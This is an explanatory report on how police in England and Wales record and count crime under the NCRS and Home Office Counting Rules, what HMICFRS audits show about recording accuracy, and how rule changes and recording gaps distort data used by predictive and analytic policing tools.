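# Police crime-recording standards and the accuracy of the data behind predictive and analytic policing

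## How a crime becomes a data point

Police crime-recording standards are the written rules police forces use to decide whether to record a report as a crime, what kind of crime it is and how many crimes to count. England and Wales have two linked sets. The National Crime Recording Standard (NCRS), in force since April 2002, sets out when a force must record a report as a crime. The Home Office Counting Rules (the Counting Rules) govern how the force classifies that crime, how many crimes it counts and when it may cancel a record. The Home Office, the government department responsible for policing, publishes the current text of both in a 98-page guide for frontline officers and staff, on a page last updated in July 2026 (Home Office, 2013).

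Police-recorded crime is the count of offences that police have entered as crimes under the recording rules. The 43 territorial forces and the British Transport Police contribute to the count. It covers only notifiable offences, which police must report to the Home Office. These are the offences that a jury could try, including minor theft, plus a few related ones that only magistrates hear, such as assault without injury. The count excludes parking offences and antisocial behaviour that falls short of a crime. Forces keep the records mainly to run investigations, so statistics, maps and predictions reuse entries that an officer or call handler typed for another purpose.

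### From the event to the dataset

Take two events. In the first, a burglar lifts the car keys from a house and drives away in the owner's car. In the second, somebody punches a person in the street and leaves them on the pavement. Both are variations on examples in HMICFRS's *Crime recording process*. (HMICFRS is His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services, which inspects police forces.)

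The police do not know about either event until somebody reports it or an officer comes across it. The householder will very probably call. Burglary is mostly well reported because home insurers typically want a police reference number before they pay, according to *The quality of police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales*, a 2024 review by the Office for Statistics Regulation, which accredits official statistics. The person on the pavement does not need a reference number for an insurer, but a passer-by dials 999 and says that someone has collapsed. Other reports arrive through the 101 non-emergency line, a web form, a station counter or a referral from social services.

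The call handler opens an incident log and gives it an opening code, which supervisors use to track incidents and decide where to send people first. The burglary gets a burglary code, and the collapse is coded "Public Safety and Welfare" because nobody has mentioned a crime. Every report has to leave a record that an auditor could later find, but forces differ in how they create it. Some log every call as an incident and send an officer, who then decides whether there was a crime. Others skip the incident log when the crime is obvious and enter it directly in the crime system. Incident logs from these two kinds of force therefore cover different sets of reports and can't be compared directly.

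The police then decide whether to record a crime. For an offence with a victim, this depends on whether the account given would probably amount to a crime in law, with no credible evidence against it. The burglary meets this test immediately, but the assault meets it only if somebody asks why the person fell. If enquiries establish that a punch caused the fall, the officer closes the incident with the code "Crime–Violent" and opens a crime record. Otherwise, the log is closed as a welfare matter and the assault never enters the crime data, even though the police attended it.

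The officer or a specialist unit must then classify the offences and count the crimes. The burglar committed two offences, burglary and theft of a motor vehicle, but the force records one crime because there was one offender and one victim. It records a burglary, so the theft of the car is not counted in the vehicle-theft figures. The count would still be one if the burglar had also punched the householder, who lives alone. Police in Scotland record most offences separately, so a break-in and an assault on the sole occupant would count as two crimes there even if no car were taken, according to the *User guide to crime statistics for England and Wales* (2026) from the Office for National Statistics (ONS), which publishes the national figures. Each record carries an offence code: 28I for the burglary of a home, 8N for an assault that injures the victim, 105A for one that does not. The force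 must enter the record on its system within 24 hours of the decision to record the crime.

Each force keeps its crime records in records management software. ONS counts five different systems in use, with 28 forces on one called Niche. Each record holds coded fields and a free-text account of what happened, and it can change as new information comes in. A theft can become a robbery when the victim mentions a threat. If an item reported stolen is later found at home, the force may cancel the crime. When people in the force disagree about a record, the force crime registrar, an official outside the operational chain of command, makes the final decision.

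The force sends its data to the Home Office once a month. Nearly all forces automatically submit individual records to a central system, the Home Office Data Hub, but Humberside still sends totals in a spreadsheet. Home Office staff compare the numbers with earlier years, check for expired offence codes and unusual numbers of cancelled crimes, and send queries back to the force. They take a snapshot of the data every quarter and pass it to ONS. The ONS bulletin of 22 October 2026 is based on a snapshot from 17 September and covers crimes up to the end of June. By this stage the burglary is one unit in a table of offence codes by police force and by community safety partnership, an area that usually matches a local authority. The table doesn't include the address, the car or the free text.

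Analysts and models can use the record at any of these points. A force's own analyst can work from the live system, which has the full detail, while a researcher using the national tables has only counts. Forces supply a separate extract for the public crime maps on police.uk. It appears sooner than the national tables, so it includes more crimes that the force will later cancel or transfer, and it leaves out any crime without a usable location. Although all three versions come from the same entries, a model built on one will not reproduce the totals in another.

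Fraud follows a separate process. Victims report it to a national centre, which records the offences itself. The City of London Police relaunched the centre as Report Fraud in December 2025.

### The other measure: the Crime Survey

The Crime Survey for England and Wales (the Crime Survey) exists because many crimes are never reported to the police. Interviewers visit a random sample of households, pick one person aged 16 or over and ask about crimes in the previous 12 months, whether or not anybody reported them. Trained coders then decide whether each incident was a crime and, if so, which one. The survey has run since 1982 with nearly the same core questions, and changes in police practice do not affect it. ONS therefore prefers it to the police figures for long-term trends in theft, criminal damage and most violence. ONS prefers the police figures for homicide, robbery and offences with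 weapons because the survey either cannot cover these crimes or finds too few victims.

The Crime Survey for England and Wales omits homicides, because the victims cannot be interviewed, and offences without a specific victim, such as drug possession. It also leaves out crimes against businesses, tourists, and people in care homes, student halls and prisons. In April 2025 it stopped interviewing children, who now have a separate online survey. Police-recorded crime includes all of these, provided that the offence is notifiable and was recorded. Respondents answer the survey's questions on domestic abuse, sexual victimisation and stalking privately on a tablet, and ONS publishes the number of victims but no count of incidents.

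The survey also has the usual weaknesses of self-reported data. ONS's *Crime in England and Wales QMI* (2026), a report on the quality of the statistics, notes that respondents include older crimes in the 12-month window, forget trivial ones, withhold painful ones, and sometimes claim to have told the police when they did not. This last error would raise the measured reporting rate. About 48% of those approached took part in the year to March 2026, down from 70% in the year to March 2019, though ONS found that the drop had little effect on the reliability of the estimates.

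For predictive policing, the survey's more serious limit is its sample size. The survey completed 31,350 interviews in the year to March 2026, and its design guarantees only 585 in each force area. Most of those people will have no crime to describe, which leaves too few cases to map burglary street by street. Mapping and forecasting tools rely on police records, despite their faults, because no other source has enough local detail.

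### The counting identity

The relation between crime and recorded crime fits on one line:

> recorded count = (true offences × reporting rate × recording rate) + offences the police discover themselves + over-recorded crimes

*True offences* here means the offences that victims suffered, counted under the Counting Rules, so the burglary with the stolen car counts as one. The *reporting rate* is the share of these that victims or witnesses report to the police. The *recording rate* is the share of reported crimes that the police record as crimes, out of those the rules require them to record.

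Offences that the police discover themselves are mostly those with no victim to report them, such as possession of drugs or a weapon, and their number depends on how hard the police look. ONS warns that counts of drug possession may indicate police activity more than criminality. Police figures also include over-recorded crimes, which are entries that should not exist under the rules, including duplicates. HMICFRS's August 2025 report *How effectively do the police record crime?* puts these at 2.3% of crimes, or about 120,000 of the 5.3 million that police recorded in the year to March 2025.

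Current figures exist for both rates. From the Crime Survey, ONS estimates that 42% of comparable crimes in the year to March 2026 came to the attention of the police. Of the crimes that do reach them, forces record 94.8%, on HMICFRS's latest estimate. Multiplying the two gives

> 0.42 × 0.948 ≈ 0.40

or about 40% of offences. Out of 1,000 offences, 420 reach the police and 398 become crime records. The 580 that nobody reports outnumber the 22 that the police fail to record by more than 26 to one, and auditors who check police files can only ever find the 22.

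Because the reporting and recording rates multiply, a change in either one looks the same in police records as a change in crime. If victims began to report half of the 1,000 offences, the police would record 474 instead of 398, a rise of 19% even though the number of offences had not changed.

The 40% is only a rough guide because the two rates cover different offences. The 42% applies to what ONS calls the comparable subset, the crimes that both the survey and the police count: assault, robbery of personal property, theft from the person, domestic burglary, vehicle-related theft, bicycle theft, and damage to homes and vehicles. The 94.8% applies to everything the police record except fraud, so it also covers sexual offences, stalking and shoplifting. The rates also cover different periods, and the national reporting rate is an average across offences that victims report at very different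 rates. Both figures exclude fraud, which makes up 4.5 million of the 9.7 million incidents in the latest survey estimate.

The survey's own count also cannot stand in for "true offences" in the identity, because it misses some crimes that the police record. If the survey counted everything the police count, police records in the comparable subset should come to a little less than the number of crimes that respondents say reached the police. In the year to March 2026, the police recorded 1.66 times that number. ONS traces most of the gap to violence, where the ratio is 2.62, and robbery, where it is 2.55. The police figures include victims under 16 and people who live outside ordinary households, whom the survey does not cover. ONS considers that this difference explains the whole gap for robbery but only part of it for violence. The gap for violence also arises because victims of domestic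 violence often do not disclose it to an interviewer, and because ONS caps the number of repeat incidents it counts for any one victim so that a few respondents don't swing the national estimate.

So the survey undercounts violence as well, and nobody directly observes the first term of the identity. The identity is still useful because whenever a recorded count changes, or differs between two places, the cause must lie in at least one of its five terms.

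### Who uses the records

Recorded crime counts have several uses. Published statistics are the regular national and local totals that ONS and the Home Office release, which voters, researchers and insurers consult. Resource allocation, the division of money and officers between forces and areas, also depends on the counts, and ONS notes that a force might get more or less funding depending on the number of crimes in its area. Hotspot maps mark where recorded crimes clustered over some past period. Place-based prediction software forecasts where crime is likely to be recorded, not where all crime will occur, because an unreported burglary is missing from both the data used to train the software and the data used to check its forecasts. Person-based risk scores are software estimates of how likely a named person is to offend or become a victim. Where a score draws on crime records, a wrong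 entry can count against that person.

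## The recording rules, step by step

The recording rules determine whether an entry in a crime system is correct, and forces must follow them. HMICFRS notes that the Police Act 1996 lets the Home Secretary require chief constables to supply crime figures in a specified form. The Home Office uses that power to impose the Counting Rules. It updates them in full every April and amends them online twice more during the year, according to North Yorkshire Police's *National Crime Recording Standards Procedure* (2026). The registrar and other specialists in each force receive the full set. Everyone else uses an abridged version, the Home Office's *Crime Recording Rules for Front line Officers and Staff* (2025), which sets out a fixed series of decisions to make about each report.

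### Incident or crime

The force must register every report as an incident unless it immediately records a crime. This rule applies whoever made the report and whether or not it describes a crime.

Police rightly do not record many incidents as crimes. A different set of rules, the National Standard for Incident Recording, covers antisocial behaviour that falls short of a crime, and ONS publishes those counts separately from recorded crime.

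The crime-related incident is an in-between category for reports that probably describe a notifiable offence but that the force has a reason not to record as crimes. Often the reason is that no victim has confirmed the offence. If a bystander reports a punch and officers cannot trace the person who was hit, or he will not confirm it, the report normally stays an incident. The same applies to a street brawl that ends before the police arrive if no victim comes forward. Doorbell or CCTV footage does not count as a report on the victim's behalf, so officers who receive it still have to look for the victim. They can record a crime without the victim's confirmation only if they have strong grounds to believe it happened and a good reason to record it.

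When somebody reports an incident that took place on school premises during school hours, the police log it as a crime-related incident and leave the school to deal with it, unless it is serious or the school, the child or a parent asks for a crime record. Two identical playground assaults can therefore be recorded differently because one parent asked. Anyone who maps violence around schools from crime records should expect gaps at the schools themselves.

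Police record an offence with a victim if, on the balance of probability, the reported circumstances amount to a crime in law and no credible evidence to the contrary is immediately available. Officers apply the law to the victim's account, starting from the position that "the victim is to be believed", and the victim's belief that a crime took place is usually enough. North Yorkshire's 2026 procedure uses the same test.

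The threshold for recording a crime is deliberately low. Officers must record a crime even if the victim confirms it but wants no investigation. They must also record it if the suspect is under 10, and so too young to be convicted, or lacks the mental capacity to form criminal intent. If the victim is drunk, officers can wait until the victim is fit to talk, unless other evidence already shows that the crime probably happened. Since April 2015 forces have also had to record crimes reported by parents, carers and professionals such as doctors and teachers, whether or not the victim confirms them. The same presumption does not apply to a suspect's counter-allegation. If a man accused of assault says he was the one attacked, officers should look for an injury, an independent witness or other support before recording his allegation as a crime.

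The test is stricter for offences with no individual victim, such as drug possession. The officer needs evidence for every element of the offence before recording it. In an example from the Home Office guide, police do not need to record a crime when someone carries a banknote stained with cocaine but does not know about the drug.

A record of assault therefore means that somebody gave a plausible account of an assault and no available evidence contradicted it. The investigation comes afterwards, so software that treats each record as an established event does not account for what the investigation might find.

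The force should record the crime on the day of the report, and at the latest 24 hours after it. Under the guide, the 24 hours start at the first report, which is stricter than starting them when the force decides there was a crime. Officers may not hold back a record while they investigate, and the rare delays need a written reason and the registrar's oversight. If the force decides not to record a crime, it must note the decision and tell the person who made the report, who can appeal.

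### Classifying and counting

The officer chooses an offence code based on the information available at the time, so the code may differ from the eventual charge without being wrong. Only the registrar or a designated decision maker, a member of staff with authority over crime records, can change it later. They must have new information or have found a mistake, and they must write the justification in the record.

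The rules also determine which force records a crime. The first choice is the force covering the suspect's location at the time, if there is clear evidence of it. Next comes the victim's location, then the victim's home. For offences that depend on a phone or the internet, the order has four places, and the victim's home is last. Threats typed in Leeds and read in Bristol therefore count in West Yorkshire's figures, if the police can establish where the sender was.

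The force then decides how many crimes to record. The general rule is one crime per victim, so a man punching three people counts as three crimes, and a group beating up one person together counts as one. But if two people attack the same victim independently, the force records two crimes.

Under the finished incident rule, the police record a sequence of offences by the same offender against the same victim as one crime when the victim reports them all at once. If a woman's partner has hit her on ten occasions, they record one crime if she reports all ten in a single call, and ten if she calls each time. The recorded count of repeated violence therefore depends on how often victims report it as well as how often it happens.

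When the merged sequence contains different types of offence, the force applies the principal crime rule and counts only one, normally the most serious. Serious violence generally outranks property crime. The next test is the maximum sentence, and the guide has a look-up table that runs from homicide down to criminal damage under £5,000. Some offences are exceptions to this merging. The force counts one rape for each person who penetrated the victim. It records modern slavery as well as the most serious other offence against the same victim, and a notifiable breach of a court order as well as any conduct crime (harassment, stalking, or controlling or coercive behaviour).

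An investigation can also lead a force to record an offence it had merged into another. If an attacker breaks the victim's phone during an assault, the force records only the assault. If the evidence later supports a charge for the damage but not for the assault, the force may record criminal damage as a second crime and attach the charge to that. The count then goes from one to two, perhaps months after the event, because of what prosecutors thought they could prove. The Home Office's *Outcomes for Recorded Crimes* (2026) retains this rule.

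### Cancellations, unconfirmed rapes and the registrar

Once a force has recorded a crime, it can remove the record on only five grounds, coded C1 to C5. It can transfer the crime to the force in whose area it happened (C1). It can cancel the record because new evidence shows that no crime took place (C2), because it duplicates another record (C3) or because somebody entered it by mistake (C4). It can also cancel the record of certain assaults because the evidence shows self-defence (C5).

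C2 has the most demanding standard because it reverses the presumption in the victim's favour. It requires documented "additional verifiable information" compelling enough to convince the decision maker that no notifiable crime occurred. Even if the victim withdraws support or the police cannot charge the suspect, the crime stays on record and the case closes with an outcome code, such as the one for evidential difficulties. The person who decides on C2 to C5 must be independent of the investigation. The force must tell the victim before it transfers a crime or cancels one under C2 or C5.

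Cancelled crimes are removed from the published statistics. Until 2019, forces could subtract them from their running monthly totals instead of resubmitting the data, so some quarters in the national tables contain a negative number of crimes, according to the Home Office's *Police recorded crime and outcomes open data tables user guide*.

The rules have extra safeguards for rape. Only an accredited registrar can cancel a rape record under C2, and if the force has none, the chief officer responsible for crime recording decides after taking a registrar's advice. If the force does not immediately record a rape report as a crime, it must still enter the report on the crime system under code N100. If the victim confirms an offence, the force must reclassify the record as rape without delay. Otherwise the record stays as an N100, with a subcode giving the reason: nobody has confirmed the offence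 or the victim cannot be found, credible evidence indicates that no rape occurred, or the rape happened in another force's area or abroad.

The code also covers some reports from sexual assault referral centres, where a victim can have a forensic examination without involving the police. If the centre freezes the samples in case the victim later wants to go ahead, the police log an N100. If it sends the samples to the police for analysis, they record a rape, even if they never learn the victim's name. N100s are not included in recorded crime, but the Home Office publishes tables of rape incidents alongside rape crimes, so analysts have a count of the reports that were not recorded as crimes, which is unavailable for most offences.

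The force crime registrar settles disputes over records and decides which offence is principal in a conduct-crime case when the text leaves it unclear. Auditors should not mark that decision as an error unless it is irrational or the registrar made it under undue pressure. No registrar can check every record, so forces divide the work. In North Yorkshire, officers submit the crime report, a recording team applies the test and validates the code, and a central crime management unit handles reclassifications and most cancellations. The Office for Statistics Regulation found that forces with such a unit have greater control over data quality than forces that rely on frontline officers to enter the data.

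### One report under three versions of the rules

A woman phones the police. For two months her former partner has waited outside her office and turned up uninvited at her home. During that time he scratched her car, and last week he hit her and split her lip. She has not told the police about any of it before.

Her account contains three offences. The first is stalking, which carries a maximum of six months in its basic form. The guide requires police to record a course of conduct by a former partner as stalking unless the registrar is satisfied that it is legally only harassment. The second is criminal damage, which carries three months if the damage is under £5,000. The third is assault occasioning actual bodily harm, which the rules class as assault with injury and which carries five years.

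Until 2018 the ordinary principal crime rule applied. The assault ranked highest by sentence, so police counted it and not the stalking or the damage. In April 2018 the Home Office told forces to record stalking and harassment in all cases, even alongside a more serious crime, as the Northumbria Police and Crime Commissioner's *National Press Releases* (2018) notes. The same call then produced two recorded crimes. In June 2023 the Home Office went back to a single record but usually made the conduct crime the principal one.

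| When she calls | Crimes recorded | Assaults with injury | Stalking | Criminal damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2018 | Assault with injury | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| April 2018 to June 2023 | Assault with injury, stalking | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Since June 2023 | Stalking | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last row has the same total as the first but counts a different offence. The current look-up table places basic stalking above actual bodily harm, despite a maximum sentence one-tenth as long, because the guide's general rule is to record the course of conduct "in preference to other more serious notifiable crimes". If he had strangled her or caused grievous bodily harm, that offence would outrank basic stalking and be counted instead. If the stalking had made her fear violence on at least two occasions, it would carry a maximum sentence of ten years and again rank highest.

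If he waits outside her office again the following week, the officer adds the episode to the existing stalking record and the total stays at one. The police normally record a new conduct crime only if they have dealt with him in the meantime, for instance by charging him, or if three months have passed since the last recorded incident. If he hits her again that week, however, the force must record a new assault, even though it did not count the identical assault she reported together with the stalking.

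### How rule changes move the figures

The conduct-crime rules are the clearest example of how changes in recording rules distort crime trends. The Home Office has repeatedly changed what forces must record, how they classify it and how many crimes they count, and each change has caused a sudden rise or fall in the figures that doesn't reflect a change in offending.

| Date | Change | Effect on the count |
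|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Wider list of notifiable offences, and counting by victim | Up |
| April 2002 | NCRS introduced | Up, with violent crime particularly affected |
| 2014 | Many fraud offences move from forces to a national centre | Force totals down |
| April 2015 | Reports from parents, carers and professionals need no confirmation by the victim | Up |
| July 2016 | Police count rapes by offender instead of by incident | Up |
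| April 2017 | Residential burglary takes in every building within a home's boundary | Moves between burglary categories |
| April 2018 | Conduct crimes recorded in addition to other crimes | Up |
| April 2023 | Residential burglary splits into homes and unconnected buildings | Moves within residential burglary |
| June 2023 | Conduct crime usually becomes the principal crime | Down for the offences that accompany it |
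| January 2024 | Two new codes for sending or sharing intimate images | Sexual offences up |

The biggest breaks in the data came in 1998 and 2002. In 1998 the Home Office widened the coverage of the statistics and began to count by victim, so an attack on three people that might once have been recorded as one crime now counted as three. The NCRS followed in 2002. It grew out of research by the Association of Chief Police Officers, the Home Office and the inspectorate, according to the introduction to the 2013 Counting Rules (Home Office, 2013). Its purpose was to make forces record crime consistently and on the victim's word. Recorded crime rose as a result. Violence figures were especially sensitive to the change, because so much depends on whether an officer accepts one person's account of a fight. Figures from before and after 2002 are not directly comparable, so the Home Office's open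 data tables begin in 2002/03 and ONS concentrates on trends from the same year.

A change in the recording rules does not have to break the data series if statisticians can rework the old data. In 2012 the Home Office cut the number of crime classifications from 148 to 126. The offences covered stayed the same, and a recalculated back series keeps each category consistent back to the year ending March 2003. This is only possible when the old records contain the information the new rule requires, so statisticians cannot recover assaults that officers declined to record in 2001.

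Stricter enforcement can have the same effect as a new rule. After a critical national inspection in 2014, forces began to record more of what people told them, so figures for violence, sexual offences and public order offences from before and after the change are not reliably comparable. HMICFRS estimates that forces recorded 80.5% of reported crimes in 2014 and 94.8% in 2025, and it attributes part of the improvement to rule changes. If the number of reported crimes stayed the same, that improvement alone would raise the number of records made from those reports by about 18% (94.8 ÷ 80.5 ≈ 1.18). Ashmore's *Police recorded crime rises 13%* describes a jump from 4.6 million recorded crimes to 5.2 million in the year to June 2017. ONS attributed some of the rise to better recording, and the Crime Survey at the time suggested that crime was falling.

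The rules have continued to change since 2023, mostly in smaller ways. The Home Office revised the list of notifiable offences in April 2025, December 2025 and April 2026. In April and May 2026 it also made small corrections to the passages on repeated conduct crimes and sudden deaths. The ONS guide of July 2026 still describes the 2023 rule on conduct crimes as the current one. Even a few new offence codes can noticeably affect the recorded totals. UnHerd (2026) reported that recorded sexual offences rose by 8% in the year to September 2025, to 214,816, and that official statisticians attributed part of the rise to the two codes for intimate images added in January 2024.

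Even the comparison with the Crime Survey is affected, because the survey's coders use their own offence classification, which ONS is now realigning with the current Counting Rules.

### What a break does to a forecast

When the Home Office changes the Counting Rules, it changes the unit used to count true offences in the counting identity. Forecasting software typically receives only the resulting counts by place and date, with no field that explains a jump.

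In two hypothetical neighbourhoods, the pattern of incidents in each stays the same from month to month. Before June 2023, each recorded 100 assaults with injury a month. In the first, 40 of these came from calls like the woman's, in which a former partner had also been stalking the victim. In the second, only five did. After the change, the first records 60 assaults a month and the second 95. Software that ranks areas by recent recorded assaults would put the second well ahead, and a force that followed the ranking would move officers there, although people in both places are assaulted as often as before.

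The change also distorts trends. A straight line fitted to twelve months of counts from the first neighbourhood, six from before the change and six from after it, falls by about five assaults a month. It forecasts 47 assaults for the next month and 22 five months after that, while the police go on recording 60 a month. A more flexible model would settle at 60 sooner, but it would still show the drop as a fall in violence.

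A single correction factor does not fix this. Across the two neighbourhoods the monthly total fell from 200 to 155, so an analyst might multiply all the older counts by 0.775. That gives 77.5 for each, which is 17.5 too high for the first and 17.5 too low for the second. The size of the break depends on the local mix of offences, which varies from street to street. Similarly, the burglary change of April 2017 reclassified a break-in at a garden shed as a residential burglary, which would have raised the residential figures in suburbs full of sheds and made little difference among city-centre flats.

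The safest course is to train a model only on records made since the last change that affected the offence, and accept the shorter history. The alternative is to convert older records to the new rule. For the 2023 change, a force can merge its stalking and assault records from 2018 to 2023 into single stalking crimes, provided it can match the pairs. It cannot split later records to fit the old rule, because the assault no longer has its own entry.

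### The dispute over the 2023 change

The main argument for the change is that it saves time. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which represents the heads of the forces, estimated that the new rules would save 443,000 hours of police time a year, according to the Solicitors Journal's *Home Office announces changes to police crime recording processes*. That is about five minutes for each of the 5.3 million crimes that police recorded in the year to March 2025. The figure is a forecast for the whole package of changes announced that April, so it does not show what the conduct-crime rule saved. But the 2018 rule did create duplicate work, because one phone call from one victim about one man led to two crime records, each with its own classification and outcome. Unlike the rule before 2018, the new rule usually still has police record the stalking.

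Under the Home Office guide, officers should document every offence in the crime record and investigate it fully, even when only one is counted. The Domestic Abuse Commissioner, whose statutory role is to scrutinise how public bodies respond to domestic abuse, objects in *Home Office Counting Rules* (2024) that most forces' computer systems cannot easily hold further classifications beneath the principal crime and do not automatically link crime records to each other. The Commissioner fears that the police will find it harder to notice abuse escalating or to piece together a pattern of controlling behaviour.

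The disagreement is more about what people can retrieve from the records later than about what officers write down. A detective who opens the woman's file can read about the punch. But even if every officer applied the rule perfectly, an analyst could not count how often men who stalk former partners also assault them, because the punch is recorded only in the free text. The domestic abuse flag does not help, since it marks the relationship and not the violence. The Commissioner is right about this, and ONS acknowledges that offences which often occur alongside a conduct crime no longer appear in the recorded series. Forces could keep the single record and still recover the detail if their software let officers attach a code for each further offence, though entering the codes would take up some of the minutes saved.

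## What audits show about accuracy

Since 2014, HMICFRS has measured how far officers fall short of the recording rules. In a crime data integrity audit, its inspectors compare a sample of reports made to the police with the crimes the force recorded from them.

### How an audit works

For the 2021 to 2025 audits, each force provided records of its crime-related incidents from the previous three months, along with its domestic abuse incidents, whether or not they seemed to involve a crime. HMICFRS selected 19,414 records at random, about 450 per force. Inspectors listened to the phone calls, read related paperwork such as officers' domestic abuse forms, and decided which crimes the rules required the force to record. They then checked whether the force had recorded each crime and how long it had taken to do so.

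According to the Office for Statistics Regulation, inspectors choose incidents by opening code and take those where they would expect to find a crime. The sample therefore does not represent everything the public reports. Inspectors take separate samples of violence, sexual offences and all other crime except fraud, then weight the three results to get an overall recording rate. HMICFRS checked another 5,000 records on the protection of children and vulnerable adults, reports of rape, cancelled rape records and one type of antisocial behaviour. These extra checks affect a force's grade but not its recording rate.

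Inspectors judge accuracy by their own reading of the rules. HMICFRS accepts that the rules have grey areas, so some of the measured error may be reasonable disagreement about how to apply them.

### Results since 2014

| Audit round | All crime except fraud | Violent crime | Sexual offences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 80.5% | 66.9% | 74.2% |
| 2016–20 | 89.7% | 86.8% | 93.6% |
| 2021–22 | 92.9% | 90.0% | 96.2% |
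| 2023–25 | 94.8% | 93.6% | 95.9% |

In 2014 forces failed to record a third of the violent crime and a quarter of the sexual offences reported to them. They recorded property crime better, including 89% of burglaries and 86% of criminal damage and arson, according to ONS. Most of the improvement came early. The recording rate for sexual offences had reached 93.6% by the second round and has changed little since. Violence, which in these figures includes harassment and stalking, is still the worst-recorded group. Less serious assaults made up more than half of the unrecorded violent crimes in the latest round, and conduct crimes made up 37.9%.

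HMICFRS reports that forces' recording accuracy in 2021–25 ranged from 86.4% in Nottinghamshire to 98.1% in Essex. ONS lists lower rates for Sussex (85.6%) and Hertfordshire (82.6%), and the Office for Statistics Regulation does the same for Devon and Cornwall (84.0%) and Gloucestershire (86.0%). All four forces were graded inadequate and audited a second time, so the HMICFRS range presumably uses their later results. The first results still matter to anyone using records from that period. At its first audit, Hertfordshire was recording only 75.7% of violent crime.

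With about 450 records per force, the margin of error is usually two or three percentage points. The Metropolitan Police's 91.7% could be anywhere between 89.3% and 94.1%, so the order of forces in the middle of the table means little, but the gap between Hertfordshire and Essex is far too wide to be due to chance.

A force's accuracy can also change quickly. Cleveland rose from 83.4% in 2018 to 96.4% in the 2021–22 round, while Sussex fell from 94.6% in 2016 to 85.6%. If the public had reported the same number of crimes each time, Cleveland would have recorded 16% more crimes and Sussex 10% fewer.

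A force's grade is a poor guide to its recording rate, because the grade also depends on speed, management and the extra checks. Essex has the highest recording rate in the country but is graded good, while Leicestershire, with a rate of 95.5%, is graded outstanding.

### Where forces miss the most

| What HMICFRS checked | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes in incidents closed as "antisocial behaviour personal" | 777 crimes in 2,242 incidents | 51.9% recorded |
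| Unconfirmed rape reports that required an N100 | 314 reports | 69.4% recorded |
| Reports of a conduct crime and nothing else | 513 reports to 16 forces | 74% recorded and classified correctly |
| Speed | Main sample | 78.1% recorded within 24 hours |
| Crimes against vulnerable adults and children | 50 case records and 20 referrals or emails per force | 89.5% recorded |
| Crimes linked to domestic abuse | 22.8% of all crimes | 89.9% recorded |
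| Confirmed rapes | 1,892 crimes | 93.0% recorded |

Police use the closing code "antisocial behaviour personal" for behaviour aimed at a particular person or group. Half of the 374 crimes that forces missed under this code were harassment, often by neighbours. In one case, young people threw eggs at the house of a man with learning disabilities and banged on his windows. He told the police he was afraid to go out, but the force recorded no crime. HMICFRS wrote to every force about the problem in 2021, five months into the audits, but in 2023–25 it still found many forces recording fewer than half of these crimes. An analyst who discards these incidents as "not crime" would lose about one unrecorded crime for every six incidents.

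Forces also use the antisocial behaviour code for unrelated incidents. Inspectors found it used for a broken-down car in a lay-by and an accidental 999 call from a phone in someone's pocket. Counts of antisocial behaviour are therefore unreliable too.

The domestic abuse result looks better, but it affects far more records. If 22.8% of crimes relate to domestic abuse and forces miss 10.1% of those, the missed domestic abuse crimes equal about 2.3% of all reported crime. Forces missed 7.1% of all reported crime in the 2021–22 round and 5.2% in 2023–25, so domestic abuse accounts for between about a third and a little under half of all missed crime. About four fifths of the missed domestic abuse crimes were violent.

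HMICFRS checked how 16 forces were applying the 2023 rule on conduct crimes. When a victim reported only a conduct crime, the forces recorded nothing in 21% of cases, and in another 5% they recorded harassment when the offence was stalking. Inspectors also found 301 reports in which the conduct crime came with another offence and should have been the principal crime. In just over half of these, the force recorded the other offence instead. Each such error leaves the total number of crimes correct but moves one crime from the stalking or harassment figures to those for another offence, such as assault.

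This error complicates any correction for the 2023 change. In the earlier example of two neighbourhoods, the first lost 40 of its 100 monthly assaults because stalking became the principal crime. If the force wrongly kept recording half of those cases as assaults, the recorded figure would drop to about 80 instead of 60, and an analyst who adjusted the old data to fit the written rule would remove too many assaults.

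Forces record confirmed rapes fairly well, and many of the ones they miss appear elsewhere in their records. Of the 132 missing rapes, 64 were recorded as N100s, the classification for unconfirmed reports, and 26 as a different crime, such as sexual assault. Only 42 had no record. However, forces created an N100 in only 218 of the 314 cases that required one, and they recorded some unconfirmed reports as rape crimes. The published N100 table therefore undercounts unconfirmed reports and includes some reports that should be in the crime figures.

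HMICFRS expects forces to record at least 95% of crimes within 24 hours. Five forces exceeded that and five were below 40%. One recorded 2.6% of its crimes in time and took more than a week to record most of them. A forecast based on the last seven days of that force's records would include almost none of the crimes reported that week. Part of the delay comes from checks forces make after the event, which usually improve accuracy, so a force may have to choose between speed and accuracy.

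When police forces record a crime, they nearly always enter the victim's age, sex and race, but rarely disability or sexual orientation. Crime records alone therefore cannot show whether disabled people suffer more crime in an area, or whether a model serves them worse.

### Over-recording and the missing 285,000

Inspectors judged that 379 of the 16,257 crimes that forces had recorded in the main sample, or 2.3%, should not have been recorded. Some were duplicates, some were second crimes recorded from a report that required only one, and some were accidents recorded as criminal damage. The share ranged from zero in some forces to 5% in others. HMICFRS tells forces about over-recording, but only unrecorded crimes count against their grade.

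HMICFRS combines this figure with the recording rate to estimate how many crimes are missing nationally. Police recorded 5,309,536 crimes in the year to March 2025. Removing the 2.3% leaves the crimes that police were right to record:

> 5,309,536 × (1 − 0.023) ≈ 5,187,000

These make up 94.8% of the crimes that police should have recorded, so the full number is

> 5,187,000 ÷ 0.948 ≈ 5,472,000

and the difference between the two is about 285,000 missing crimes. In 2014 HMICFRS put the number at more than 800,000.

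The published national total is missing 285,000 crimes but includes about 122,000 that should not be there, so it is only about 3% too low. These errors do not offset each other on a map, because a broken window wrongly recorded as a crime in one street does not make up for an unrecorded assault in another.

### How far to trust the audits

The 94.8% figure is probably too high for all crimes reported to the police, because inspectors mainly sample incidents that already look like crimes. For example, the incident in which a man collapsed in the street after a punch was opened under the code "Public Safety and Welfare", so if nobody asked why he fell, an auditor would probably never see the log. The antisocial behaviour check shows how poor recording can be in incidents that forces do not treat as crimes. HMICFRS does not estimate how many crimes are in the other incident types it leaves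 out.

The last two rounds also covered mostly different forces. The Office for Statistics Regulation lists 23 forces in the 2021–22 round, including the Metropolitan Police, Greater Manchester and West Midlands. Only two of the 23 have a newer score in ONS's July 2026 list of the latest results. The 94.8% therefore appears to come from the other 20 forces and a few repeat audits, and some of the rise from 92.9% may reflect which forces were in each round. If the forces from the 2021–22 round still record 92.9% of reported crime, the national rate is between the two figures and the number of missing crimes is between 285,000 and 396,000.

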